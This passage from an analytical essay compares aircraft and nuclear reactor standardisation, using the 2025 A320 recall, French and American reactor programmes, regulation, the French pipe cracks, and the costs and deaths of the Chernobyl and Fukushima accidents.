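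For most of these aircraft, a mechanic plugged a device in at the cockpit and loaded the previous version of the software, which took two or three hours. Some older aircraft needed a new computer, and at least one major airline did not have enough loading devices. Even so, Airbus (2025) announced on 1 December that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the modification.

| | 787 batteries, 2013 | 737-9 door plugs, 2024 | A320-family software, 2025 |
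|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft affected | 50 | 171 | Up to about 6,000 |
| What went wrong first | Two batteries overheated | One plug came off | One aircraft pitched down |
| Correction | New battery installation | Inspection and repair of the bolts | Previous software, or another computer |
| Work on each aircraft | About five days | Up to about 12 hours | Two or three hours for most |
| Until most were flying again | Over three months | About a month | About three days |

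The number of aircraft had little to do with how long each grounding lasted. Airbus was quick because it could return to an earlier version of the software, which airlines had used without this problem. If that version had contained the same flaw, thousands of aircraft might have stayed grounded while engineers wrote and tested a new one, as the 787s did while Boeing redesigned their battery.

The recall also showed that manufacturers don't always know the exact configuration of the aircraft in service. Aaj TV's *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025) cites industry sources who said that reporting delays left Airbus without a current list of the software on each aircraft. The first alert had no serial numbers, so airlines had to work out which of their jets it covered. Several then found that fewer were affected than they had feared.

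Still, one incident with no serious injuries led to corrections across almost the entire affected fleet within about a month. In a fleet of many different designs, fewer aircraft would have had this flaw, but each design's own flaws would have needed separate corrections.

The disruption was worst for the airlines that had gained most from flying a single family of aircraft. Avianca, in Colombia, expected to modify more than 70% of its fleet and stopped selling tickets for travel before 9 December, according to CTV News. Its passengers could wait or fly with another airline. A country can less easily wait for electricity, as France found when a shared defect forced it to shut down several of its similar reactors at once.

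## Why reactors have not been standardised in the same way

Nuclear companies have wanted standard reactors since the 1970s. Standardisation means building and operating many units to one controlled design, with as few differences as possible. France and South Korea came fairly close to this, but the United States did not. Engineers and economists still disagree about why.

### What "the same reactor" means

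*Nuclear Power Plant Standardization*, a 1981 study for the US Congress, describes several concepts of standardisation that would require very different things from companies and regulators. Three are relevant to the comparison with aircraft.

| What stays the same | How aviation secures it | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The design on paper | Type certificate | US design certification |
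| The plant as built | Production certificate | A series of French reactors |
| The configuration through life | Airworthiness directives and maintenance records | Modifications that one owner makes across a series |

Most American plants with nominally the same design differ in practice. A vendor such as Westinghouse sold the reactor, its main pumps and its steam generators. An architect-engineer, the firm that designs the rest of the plant and usually manages construction, then arranged the buildings, pipes and cables to suit each customer. Two plants with the same reactor model could therefore have different control rooms and emergency generators.

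In 1973 a group of US electricity companies tried to order complete plants to one design. They planned at least five and finished two, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas. Even two reactors on the same site can differ in ways that matter. The two at Diablo Canyon in California are mirror images of each other. In 1981 the owner discovered that its engineers had used a diagram for the wrong unit to calculate earthquake loads on some of the pipes. The NRC then suspended the plant's new licence.

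Plants also become less alike as they age, because owners replace steam generators, raise the power and install new electronics. The French state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), limits this by making the same batch of changes to each reactor in a series, usually during the safety review each one undergoes every ten years. In the United States, each owner decides on many changes itself and needs the NRC's prior approval only for those that meet certain criteria.

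### Earthquakes, rivers and grids

Airliners all fly through much the same air, but a reactor has to be designed for the ground, cooling water and grid at its site. American grids run at 60 cycles a second and European and Chinese grids at 50, so turbines and pumps turn at different speeds. Grid planners also prefer that no single unit supply more than about a tenth of a grid's capacity, because a unit may stop without warning. By that rule, a 1,600-megawatt reactor needs a grid of at least 16,000 megawatts, which many countries don't have.

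Designers can deal with much of this by designing for conditions severe enough to cover most sites. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to withstand earthquake ground acceleration of up to 0.3 times gravity. An owner in a region with few earthquakes pays for strength that its plant will probably never need, but can use the same design as other owners.

The French experience suggests that site conditions are a fairly weak excuse for not standardising reactors. EDF built 34 reactors of 900 megawatts at nine sites, on rivers, an estuary and the North Sea coast. At Cruas, in the Rhône valley, engineers had to allow for a stronger earthquake than the standard design could withstand, so EDF put the reactors on flexible bearings and left the plant above them largely unchanged.

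Safety still depends on parts that engineers adapt to each site, such as flood walls and water intakes, so reactors of the same standard design can differ in how well they are protected against their surroundings. The reactors that lost safety pumps in the 1999 flood at Blayais belonged to the standard 900-megawatt series.

### The pursuit of larger units

In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts for Browns Ferry, when no commercial American reactor even half that size was running. A large reactor needs only one control room and one set of guards, so buyers expected it to cost less per kilowatt. Each increase in size meant a new design, and vendors often sold a new design before anyone had operated the previous one.

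France took the same path in larger and more orderly steps. The figures in the table come from *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009).

| French series | Size | Number built | Average construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0, CP1 and CP2, under Westinghouse licence | 900 MW | 34 | 63 to 67 months |
| P4, under Westinghouse licence | 1,300 MW | 8 | 78 months |
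| P'4, with more French engineering | 1,300 MW | 12 | 90 months |
| N4, a new French design | 1,500 MW | 4 | 126 months |

EDF changed its reactor designs a great deal between series but was strict about keeping them the same within each one. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company for much of this period, recalled that when an engineer had a clever idea, managers would file it for the next series, "but right now, we change nothing".

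Grubler, an energy researcher in Austria, wanted to know how this affected costs, but EDF had not published the cost of each reactor. He estimated the cost per kilowatt from EDF's total construction spending for each year and the building dates of every reactor, assuming that spending on a reactor rises to a peak and then falls. He repeated this under 24 sets of assumptions. In constant francs, the N4 reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, with a range of 3 to 4.2.

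The French state auditor published actual construction costs in 2012. *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used them and found that costs rose by a factor of only about 1.5 between the first unit and the last. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) added engineering expenses from EDF and found a rise by a factor of 2.4, from about €920 per kilowatt for a pair of reactors finished in 1980 to €2,200 for a pair finished in 2000.

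Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of reactors at each end. Grubler and two colleagues later objected that the auditor had left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. That is about 14% of the auditor's total, so it could explain the difference only if nearly all of it was spent on the last few reactors. French reactors certainly became more expensive, but probably by a factor of less than 3.5.

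The role of size is less clear. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque find that making a French reactor 1% larger raised its cost by 1.31%, so bigger reactors cost more per kilowatt. But Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, who also include American plants, estimate that a reactor 10% larger costs about 5% less per kilowatt, even after allowing for the longer time it takes to build. French reactors grew only when EDF started a new series, which makes it very difficult to separate the effect of size from that of the design change. The American data are better for this purpose because sizes varied more.

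Grubler puts most of the blame on the new designs. He also reports that Philippe Girard, who helped write an official French study of nuclear costs, compared the obsession with size to aircraft makers building only wide-body jets.

### Few orders and many buyers

Four American vendors sold large water-cooled reactors to dozens of electricity companies, and about a dozen architect-engineers designed the plants around them. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's sample included 98 American reactors, about the number of A320-family jets that Airbus delivers in two months.

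They measured variety by squaring each model's share of the reactors under construction in a country and adding up the squares. The index is 1 if every reactor is the same model and 0.2 if there are five models in equal numbers.

| Country | Reactors | Average index | Average construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98 | 0.15 | 9.3 years |
| Japan | 50 | 0.34 | 4.1 years |
| Canada | 22 | 0.36 | 7.1 years |
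| France | 58 | 0.47 | 6.5 years |
| South Korea | 23 | 0.67 | 4.9 years |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 0.86 | 8.6 years |

The American figure is equivalent to building six or seven different models at once. Across the six countries, more uniform programmes tended to build reactors faster, after adjusting for size, electricity demand and nuclear accidents elsewhere. Based on the coefficients in the various statistical models, a US programme as uniform as the French one would have built its reactors 9% to 17% faster. The actual difference between the two countries was 30%, so variety accounts for perhaps a third to a half of it.

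Britain is an exception, with the highest index but nearly the slowest construction, probably because the index counts designs on paper. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors belonged to one type, but competing consortia designed the first stations separately, and the station at Dungeness took almost two decades to produce power.

The same study also looked at costs in France and the United States, using 128 observations. Cost and construction time affect each other, so the study used expected growth in electricity demand to separate the two effects. Expected growth influences how quickly a company wants its plant but should not affect what concrete and labour cost. The choice is reasonable but imperfect, because American demand growth slowed in the 1970s, just as safety rules were becoming stricter.

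Repetition saved money only when the same architect-engineer built the same model again. The estimated saving on the second unit was 12.4%. If the coefficient behind that estimate works like the one in Wright's learning curve, as the study's description implies, the saving is closer to 8% for each doubling of the number of units built, compared with the 20% Wright found for aircraft labour. Experience with other models did not reduce costs and was associated with longer construction times.

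The variety of reactors also seems to have made plants harder to run. *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power* compares operating records and concludes that having several reactor types and few sites with more than one unit considerably worsened the performance of American plants, while standard designs improved the performance of French ones.

Buyers are not always free to settle on a single reactor design. *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program* reports that in 2000 China had three reactors and eight more under construction, and was buying from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian vendors for four sites. It did so partly because it was short of finance.

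### South Korea and the argument over costs

South Korea did the reverse. It began by importing large foreign reactors, then settled on a 1,000-megawatt design derived from an American one and built 12 reactors to it. One state-owned company owns and operates all the country's plants and oversees their design and construction, so the experience stayed within that company.

South Korea is the central case in a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, which covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises the results. The three researchers used overnight cost, which leaves out interest, as if a plant were built in one night. Costs rose very steeply in the United States, rose much less in several other countries, and fell steadily in South Korea. They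 conclude that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

Three researchers whose earlier work they had challenged replied. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, made four main objections:

- Overnight cost leaves out interest, which grows when construction takes longer.
- The small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s say little about plants of 1,000 megawatts.
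- The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody independent had audited them.
- South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern period.

In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics had confused several things, including the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs. They are right that these are separate questions, because a country's reactors can become cheaper over time and still exceed their budgets.

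The objection about interest is weakest for South Korea. Its reactors took about five years to build on average, so including interest would widen its advantage over the United States. The lack of an audit is a more serious problem. In 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts in South Korean plants, and in May 2013 regulators kept three reactors shut so that workers could replace control cables with falsified test results. When a single buyer relies on a small group of suppliers, fraud can spread from plant to plant as easily as a standard design. Even so, the scandal does not account for decades of fast construction, and South Korea remains the best evidence that repetition can work.

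### Building on site

Unlike aircraft makers, reactor builders assemble most of each plant outdoors, with a crew that may never have worked together and will probably break up afterwards.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines the effect of this on American costs. Among 107 plants, the cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time the industry doubled its total capacity. Costs also rose within each of the four reactor models with more than 8,000 megawatts installed in the country, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

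Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that plants with the same reactor model still differed in other parts of their design and construction, so their result does not necessarily show that standardisation failed. It is compatible with a saving that appears only when the same firm builds the same model again.

One study traced rising costs using a government database that divides the cost of a typical Westinghouse plant into 61 items. Although the reactor model stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, the plant's cost rose, and 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering offices, site supervisors and temporary buildings.

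They also modelled the containment building in detail. By 1987 workers were installing about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour than in 1976. Interviews at the time suggested that craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for materials and tools, working in overcrowded areas or getting in the way of other crews. The containment makes up only a few per cent of a plant's cost, but similar work with steel and concrete is done across the site.

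Prefabrication did not solve the problem at the most recent American projects. Westinghouse designed parts of the AP1000 as steel modules that workers fill with concrete. At Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, which its owners abandoned in 2017, crews still placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume.

However, site construction alone does not explain the American record. Japanese and South Korean companies also built their plants on site, in four or five years. Site construction does make a project vulnerable to poor management and late changes, which would be easier to control in a factory.

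### Rules that changed during construction

American companies often blame the regulator for those late changes. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. In the early 1970s a court required environmental reviews of all licensing decisions, which added about two years to pending decisions. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC changed many requirements for half-built plants.

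Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania has two Westinghouse reactors of the same basic model. Unit 1 got its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating licence six years later. Unit 2 got its construction permit in May 1974 and its operating licence 13 years later. The plant was also the model for France's first standard series, whose reactors took five to six years each, less than half as long as Unit 2.

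Economic conditions, as well as changing rules, separated the two units. Electricity demand grew more slowly than companies had expected, interest rates were high, and some owners delayed plants they no longer needed urgently. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of US nuclear cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs in seven countries turned from falling to rising in the late 1960s and 1970s, which also puts the start of the problem before the accident.

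At least one owner avoided most of the delay. The second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida was under construction when the accident happened, but its owner finished it in about six years, at a cost the Breakthrough Institute calls relatively competitive.

Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30% of the rise in containment costs between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspections and quality checks that interrupted work on site. Another 30% came from redesign, partly for safety, and the rest came mainly from lower productivity that no rule directly required. Regulation was much more stable in France, but costs still rose. Grubler thinks safety improvements contributed little to that increase, while Escobar Rangel and Lévêque find that reactors with better safety records cost more to build. Nobody has cleanly separated these effects. Rule changes probably mattered a lot in the United States, but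 they can't be the general reason why reactors differ.

### What a US design certification settles

Under the older American procedure, a company could start building with only a general description of its reactor. It applied for an operating licence later, and risked having to rebuild finished work if the NRC objected to the details. In the late 1980s the NRC created another procedure, meant to settle most disputes before construction starts.

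Design certification is the nearest nuclear equivalent of an airliner's type certificate. The NRC reviews a design without reference to any site and certifies it by issuing a rule. According to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), a licence applicant can then cite the rule, and the NRC cannot reopen issues the rule settled unless significant new information appears. As of early 2025, a certification lasted 15 years and the holder could renew it.

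| Question | Where the NRC settles it |
|---|---|
| Is the design of the reactor and its safety systems acceptable? | Design certification |
| Do earthquakes and floods at this site stay within the limits the design assumes? | Site permit or combined licence |
| Are cooling water, emergency plans and security adequate here? | Site permit or combined licence |
| Can this company build and run the plant? | Combined licence |
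| Did the builders follow the approved design? | Inspections and tests before fuel loading |

A combined licence covers both construction and operation, but each reactor, unlike a new aircraft from an approved factory, still needs permission to start. At Vogtle Unit 3, the builders had to pass about 400 separate checks before they could load fuel.

The NRC's *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors* lists seven certified designs, of which American companies have built only the AP1000. Certification lowers one risk for a buyer, but it does not ensure that anyone will order the reactor. It can also fix a design too early. The National Academies blame part of Vogtle's delay and extra cost on significant changes that became necessary during construction. Each change to the licensed design could need a new approval.

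### Six AP1000s and two designs

The six AP1000s now running follow two versions of the design. The NRC certified the first in 2006 and approved a revised version in 2011, after it began requiring new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft. The four Chinese units follow the earlier version, and the two at Vogtle follow the later one, which has a different kind of outer wall.

Neither China nor the United States gained much from building the same design more than once. China began its four units in 2009 and 2010 and finished them between 2018 and early 2019, several years late. Vogtle's two units began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late, and the project's cost rose from an early estimate of $14 billion to around $35 billion. Construction of every later unit began long before the first was finished, so engineers had to correct the same mistakes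 in several half-built plants at once. An aircraft maker would have the same trouble if it started building its first six aircraft together before testing one.

There are still some signs of learning. The US Department of Energy has estimated that Vogtle's second unit cost about 30% less than its first, though part of that gap is probably because work that served both units was charged to the first. Since 2022, China has been building more reactors of a closely related design, now with complete drawings and experienced suppliers, and they will be a better test.

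### Separate national regulators

Each time a vendor sells a design in a new country, another regulator has to review it. CORDEL, the industry group that admires aviation's mutual acceptance of certificates, has worked since 2007 to reduce this repetition. In Nuclear Engineering International, three of its members write that licensing has led to changes in the AP1000, the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR) and two other designs from country to country. A project that should have benefited from earlier ones becomes a first of its kind again. EDF says it made about 7,000 changes to the EPR to meet British requirements at Hinkley Point, although it also had an interest in attributing the plant's rising cost to outside causes.

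Carson, Nichols and Mirmiran (2023), in *A Framework for International Regulatory Efficiency to Accelerate Nuclear Deployment*, estimate that one national design review costs $240 million to $300 million. About $60 million of that goes to the regulator, and the vendor spends the rest on supporting the review. Four separate reviews could cost more than a billion dollars. That expense is tolerable when spread over several large plants at more than ten billion dollars each, but much harder to bear for a small reactor or for a country that wants only one. Redesign and delay are likely to cost more than the reviews.

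CORDEL proposes that regulators work together on particular designs, starting with low-risk steps such as exchanging review documents, until one can use all or part of another's conclusions. It doesn't propose a world nuclear regulator, and each regulator would still make its own decision. The vendor would have to finish more of the design before submitting it.

Regulators have good reasons to be careful. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each country is responsible for the reactors on its territory, and its own people would suffer most from an accident. Its inspectors will also supervise each plant for 60 years or more, and they learn how it works by reviewing it. Laws and public hearings also differ between countries.

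A second review can also find a design problem. In November 2009 the British, Finnish and French regulators jointly told the EPR's designers that its everyday control system and its safety system were not independent enough of each other, which made a common-cause failure possible. The designers had to change the system. The case also supports CORDEL, because the three regulators compared their findings and agreed on one public position.

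National regulators can accept each other's approvals of containers for shipping radioactive material, but such arrangements can easily lapse. The World Nuclear Association's *Harmonization of Reactor Design Evaluation and Licensing* (2020) describes a uranium container that French regulators approved in December 2018. The Netherlands and Sweden accepted the approval within six weeks, after mostly administrative checks. The United States took until October 2019. Britain and France had agreed in 2006 to accept each other's approvals of such containers, but the agreement ended because officials didn't hold the regular meetings it required. The association acknowledges that a container is far simpler than a reactor.

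Cooperation on reactor regulation has grown but remains voluntary. The International Atomic Energy Agency started a harmonisation programme in 2022. The Canadian and US regulators have reviewed parts of some designs together since 2019, and Britain joined them in 2024. French, Finnish and Czech regulators did an early joint review of a small French reactor. In September 2025 the British and US governments agreed that their regulators should make more use of each other's design assessments, to shorten reviews to about two years. None of these arrangements goes as far as validation does in aviation.

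### The cracks in France's reactors

In late 2021 inspectors at the Civaux plant in western France found cracks near welds in pipes that connect the emergency cooling system to the reactor's main circuit. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension cracks slowly in a chemical environment that would otherwise do it little harm. EDF soon found similar cracks in other reactors and shut down all four in the N4 series.

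By the spring of 2022, EDF had stopped 12 of its 56 reactors to look for cracks or repair them. It eventually identified the four N4s and 12 P'4s as the most vulnerable. These 16 reactors make up about a third of France's nuclear capacity. Workers had to cut out and replace sections of pipe, which took months at each reactor.

France's nuclear output fell 23%, from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, the lowest figure in more than thirty years. The causes included cracks from corrosion and a backlog of maintenance delayed by the pandemic. Before the corrosion problem appeared, EDF expected to produce 330 to 360 terawatt-hours in 2022. By May it had cut this forecast to between 280 and 300, mainly because of the cracks, which suggests that they reduced output by around 55 terawatt-hours. France imported more electricity than it exported that year, for the first time since 1980, during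 a European gas shortage.

Engineers traced much of the difference between reactors to the shape of the pipes. The 900-megawatt series kept roughly to Westinghouse's pipe layout. French engineers changed the route for the later designs, which allowed water at different temperatures to settle in layers in the pipe and put more stress on the metal. Standardisation spread the flaw through two whole series, but France's older reactors largely escaped it because their design was different. If all 56 reactors had been P'4s, EDF might have had to choose between running them with suspect pipes and shutting down much of the country's electricity supply.

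Reactors of different designs can have the same flaw if their parts come from the same supplier. In 2016 the French regulator found that steel in the steam generators of 18 reactors contained too much carbon in places, which could make it brittle. The parts had come from two forges, one French and one Japanese, and EDF had to stop many of the reactors for tests.

### How many designs to try

A country that builds only one reactor design gets the full benefit of repetition, but it may have picked a poor one. If it tries several, it learns which is best but pays for more first-of-a-kind units. David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, treat this as a choice about when to standardise, since a country can start with several designs and standardise later.

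As a simplified example, suppose a country wants 32 reactors. The first unit of any design costs between 80 and 120, with every value equally likely, and nobody knows the cost until the unit is finished. Each time the number of units built to a design doubles, the cost of the next unit falls by 8%.

| Strategy | Expected average cost per reactor |
|---|---|
| Pick one design and build 32 | 74 |
| Try two, then build only the cheaper | 70 |
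| Try four, then build only the cheapest | 69 |
| Try eight, then build only the cheapest | 73 |
| Keep building all eight, four of each | 91 |

The number of designs a country tries makes little difference here, as long as it then chooses one. Never choosing is expensive, and the United States nearly did that. According to Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, David and Rothwell blame the lack of standardisation for the "ballooning" of American construction costs. France avoided most of the trial stage by adopting a Westinghouse design that American companies had already built and operated.

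Experimenting is harder in practice than in the example. A reactor takes five to ten years to build, and a country that waits for the results of four trials may lose its trained workers, or its enthusiasm, before it knows which to repeat. Some faults also stay hidden for decades. The Civaux reactor had been running for more than twenty years when inspectors found the cracks, so no reasonable trial would have exposed them.

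This is an argument for keeping two good designs even after a country knows which is slightly better. In the same example, building 16 reactors of each of two equally cheap designs would cost about 8% more than building 32 of one, but a design flaw would shut down at most half the fleet, as long as the two designs did not share the faulty part.

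## What the worst accident costs in each industry

France lost electricity and money because of the pipe cracks, but workers found them before they led to an accident. An accident would have caused far greater losses. Aircraft and reactors differ greatly in how an emergency ends and in how much damage the worst accident does.

### Landing an aircraft and cooling a reactor

An emergency on an airliner ends once the plane has stopped on the ground and everyone has got out. Manufacturers must show that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds through half the exits. Landing the plane can be extremely difficult for the crew, but it does not take long. The A330 that ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001 glided for about 19 minutes, and a twin-engine airliner with 180-minute approval should always be within three hours of a runway.

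A reactor's nearest equivalent to a parked airliner is cold shutdown, which TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* describes as a stable condition with the reactor water below 100°C. Stopping the chain reaction takes seconds, but operators then have to remove the decay heat.

The U.S. Department of Energy's training handbook *Decay Heat* (1992) puts this heat at about 7% of the reactor's previous power just after shutdown, 2% after an hour and 1% after a day. A large reactor that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. The last column of the table shows how much water, starting at 20°C, the decay heat would boil away.

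| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 210 MW | 290 tonnes an hour |
| One hour | 2% | 60 MW | 80 tonnes an hour |
| One day | 1% | 30 MW | 40 tonnes an hour |

The decline slows down because the shortest-lived atoms decay first. During the first days, the heat falls roughly with the fifth root of the time *t* since shutdown:

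Decay heat ∝ *t*^(−0.2)

By this rule, the heat halves each time *t* increases by a factor of 32, so after 32 hours it is still half of what it was after one hour.

The World Nuclear Association's *Fukushima Daiichi Accident* shows how little margin the operators had after the flood. Unit 1 lost its cooling an hour after the earthquake, Unit 3 after 36 hours and Unit 2 after 70. In each case, fuel damage began three to eight hours later.

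Two months after the accident, Units 2 and 3 were each still producing about 3 megawatts of heat. By March 2016, the three damaged cores together were producing only about one megawatt, so workers could interrupt the cooling for up to two days. Used fuel in storage ponds also needs cooling. Unit 4 was not running when the earthquake struck, but its pond needed about 100 tonnes of water a day.

### Deaths, displacement and land

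The deadliest accident in aviation was the collision of two Boeing 747s on a runway in Tenerife in March 1977. A future accident could kill more people, since an Airbus A380 may carry more than 850 and could crash in a city. But the death toll is limited to the people on board and in the path of the wreckage, and nobody has to abandon the surrounding region.

| | Tenerife, 1977 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
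|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within months from the crash, explosion or radiation | 583 | About 30 | None |
| Projected later cancer deaths | None | 4,000 to 60,000 | Too few to detect, up to about 1,100 |
| People who had to move | None | About 350,000 | More than 100,000 |
| Land lost to use | None | About 7,800 km² of farmland at first | About 300 km² still closed |
| Estimated cost | Two aircraft and compensation | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $150 billion |
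| Time to deal with it | Investigators reported after 19 months | Still continuing after 40 years | At least until the 2040s |

The number of early deaths at Chernobyl is fairly certain. Two workers died on the night of the explosion, and 28 plant workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within about four months. Radioactive iodine later caused thyroid cancer in people who had been exposed to it as children, mostly by drinking contaminated milk. Doctors can usually treat this cancer, but about 15 of these patients had died by 2005.

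Estimates of the other cancer deaths vary widely because researchers calculate them from doses instead of counting patients. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues at the International Agency for Research on Cancer included the rest of Europe and projected about 16,000 by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. A report for Green members of the European Parliament gave 30,000 to 60,000. Much of the difference comes from how many lightly exposed people each group includes.

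At Fukushima the evacuation killed far more people than radiation has. The World Nuclear Association states that the nuclear accident caused no deaths, but it also reports an official count of 2,313 disaster-related deaths among the prefecture's evacuees. The dead include frail patients whose care was disrupted during the move and people who had been under long stress in temporary housing.

Some of those people would have died after the earthquake and tsunami even without a meltdown. In neighbouring Miyagi and Iwate, disaster-related deaths were roughly a tenth of the number of people killed directly or missing. The same proportion in Fukushima would be fewer than 200 deaths. The nuclear evacuation therefore probably accounts for about 2,000 deaths, and there seems to be no good reason to leave them out of a comparison with air crashes.

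The claim of no radiation deaths is also open to dispute. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted a plant worker's fatal lung cancer as work-related, though it requires less evidence for compensation than scientific proof would. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University projected 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, expects no detectable rise in cancer among residents. Doctors have found hundreds of thyroid cancers in young residents, which UNSCEAR attributes to very sensitive screening, but some epidemiologists dispute that explanation.

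### Decades of cleaning up

Japan's official estimate for compensation, decontamination and dismantling the Fukushima plant is ¥23.4 trillion. In 2019 the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, put the total between ¥35 trillion and ¥81 trillion, depending mainly on what happens to the contaminated water and soil. *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Japan's Board of Audit warned in November 2026 that decommissioning might cost considerably more than planned.

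TEPCO could not pay such sums itself, so the state advanced the money for compensation. Japan's Board of Audit calculated that the government will recover it in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, or 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stays at its current level (日本時事新聞, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院*, 2026).

Workers also scraped contaminated soil from fields and gardens. About 14 million cubic metres of it are in interim storage, and the law requires final disposal outside the prefecture by March 2045. Yokota (2026) writes in *Fukushima Holds About 14 Million Cubic Metres of Removed Soil* that the government plans to start choosing sites around 2030. In the summer of 2026, the government began using a total of about two cubic metres of the soil in flower beds at government buildings in Sendai and Saitama.

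More than 22,600 people were still displaced in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). That August, 176 evacuees who had moved to Hokkaido settled their lawsuit with TEPCO. Their leader called the settlement far from enough and said they could not endure any more exhaustion (Japan Times, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026).

The work at Chernobyl began earlier and is no closer to an end. In 2016, engineers moved a steel arch intended to last a century over the destroyed reactor. A drone hit the arch in February 2025 and left a hole of more than 500 square feet (46 square metres) in its outer cladding. *Chernobyl Drone Attacks Gamble With Safety of Millions, UNDP Warns* (Sadler, 2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency has concluded that the arch can no longer perform its main function of containing radioactive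 material.

### The price of a lesson

Aviation became safe partly by investigating hundreds of crashes. Each was a disaster for the people involved, but the losses were limited. The airline replaced the aircraft, insurers paid the families, and other flights continued while investigators worked. If reactors needed as many accidents to become as safe, no country would accept the damage. This argument goes beyond Downer, who stresses how few lessons reactors provide rather than how much damage each would involve.

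Devanney puts the number of people killed in commercial air crashes since 1960 at 46,000. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so those deaths cost roughly $600 billion, or four times the official estimate for Fukushima. Aviation had 645 fatal jet accidents and many propeller crashes to learn from, while the nuclear industry would have had only four accidents as costly as Fukushima for the same total cost.

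The calculation uses an American value for deaths everywhere and leaves out the cost of the aircraft, but no reasonable correction would close a gap that large. Airlines and their insurers also spread the cost of crashes over more than sixty years, while one company faced the bill for Fukushima more or less at once.

The argument is weaker for meltdowns that stay inside the plant. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took about 14 years and cost roughly $1 billion, but researchers have found no clear harm to people nearby, and the industry learned a great deal from the accident. Nuclear power can therefore tolerate some core damage and learn from it, as long as the containment holds, and it can learn from near misses at almost no cost. But nobody can be sure beforehand which accidents will stay small. Designers can try to limit the damage by choosing the reactor's size and type, and a proposed US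 rule for microreactors would set limits on an accident's consequences.

### Harm per unit of electricity

Supporters of nuclear power answer that the average harm is already very low. Oscar Archer, writing for the campaign group Energy for Humanity, cites a 2006 European figure of 0.022 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours). Reactors had generated about 69,760 terawatt-hours by the end of 2011, which at that rate works out to about 1,500 deaths in total, or an average of 26 a year.

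That total is too low, because the evacuation of Fukushima alone caused more deaths. The table recalculates the rate by dividing deaths from the accidents by the roughly 105,000 terawatt-hours that reactors had produced by the end of 2025. Each row includes all 2,313 deaths among Fukushima's evacuees but omits deaths from ordinary accidents in mines and plants. It also omits deaths from Chernobyl's evacuation, for which no comparable count exists.

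| Chernobyl deaths included | Total deaths | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths and known fatal thyroid cancers | 2,400 | 0.02 |
| Chernobyl Forum's projection | 6,300 | 0.06 |
| Cardis and colleagues' central projection | 18,300 | 0.17 |
| Highest projection in the Green report | 62,300 | 0.6 |

A widely used estimate for Europe is about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, nearly all from air pollution, and about 3 for gas. Even in the most pessimistic row, nuclear power's death rate is one-fortieth of coal's. The choice of row matters more when comparing nuclear power with wind and solar, whose rates are usually estimated at a few hundredths of a death per terawatt-hour.

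The average financial cost of accidents is also modest. Belarus and Ukraine have estimated their losses from Chernobyl at about $235 billion and $200 billion, respectively. Adding the cost of Fukushima and dividing the total by all the nuclear electricity ever produced gives about half a cent per kilowatt-hour.

### The dispute over low doses

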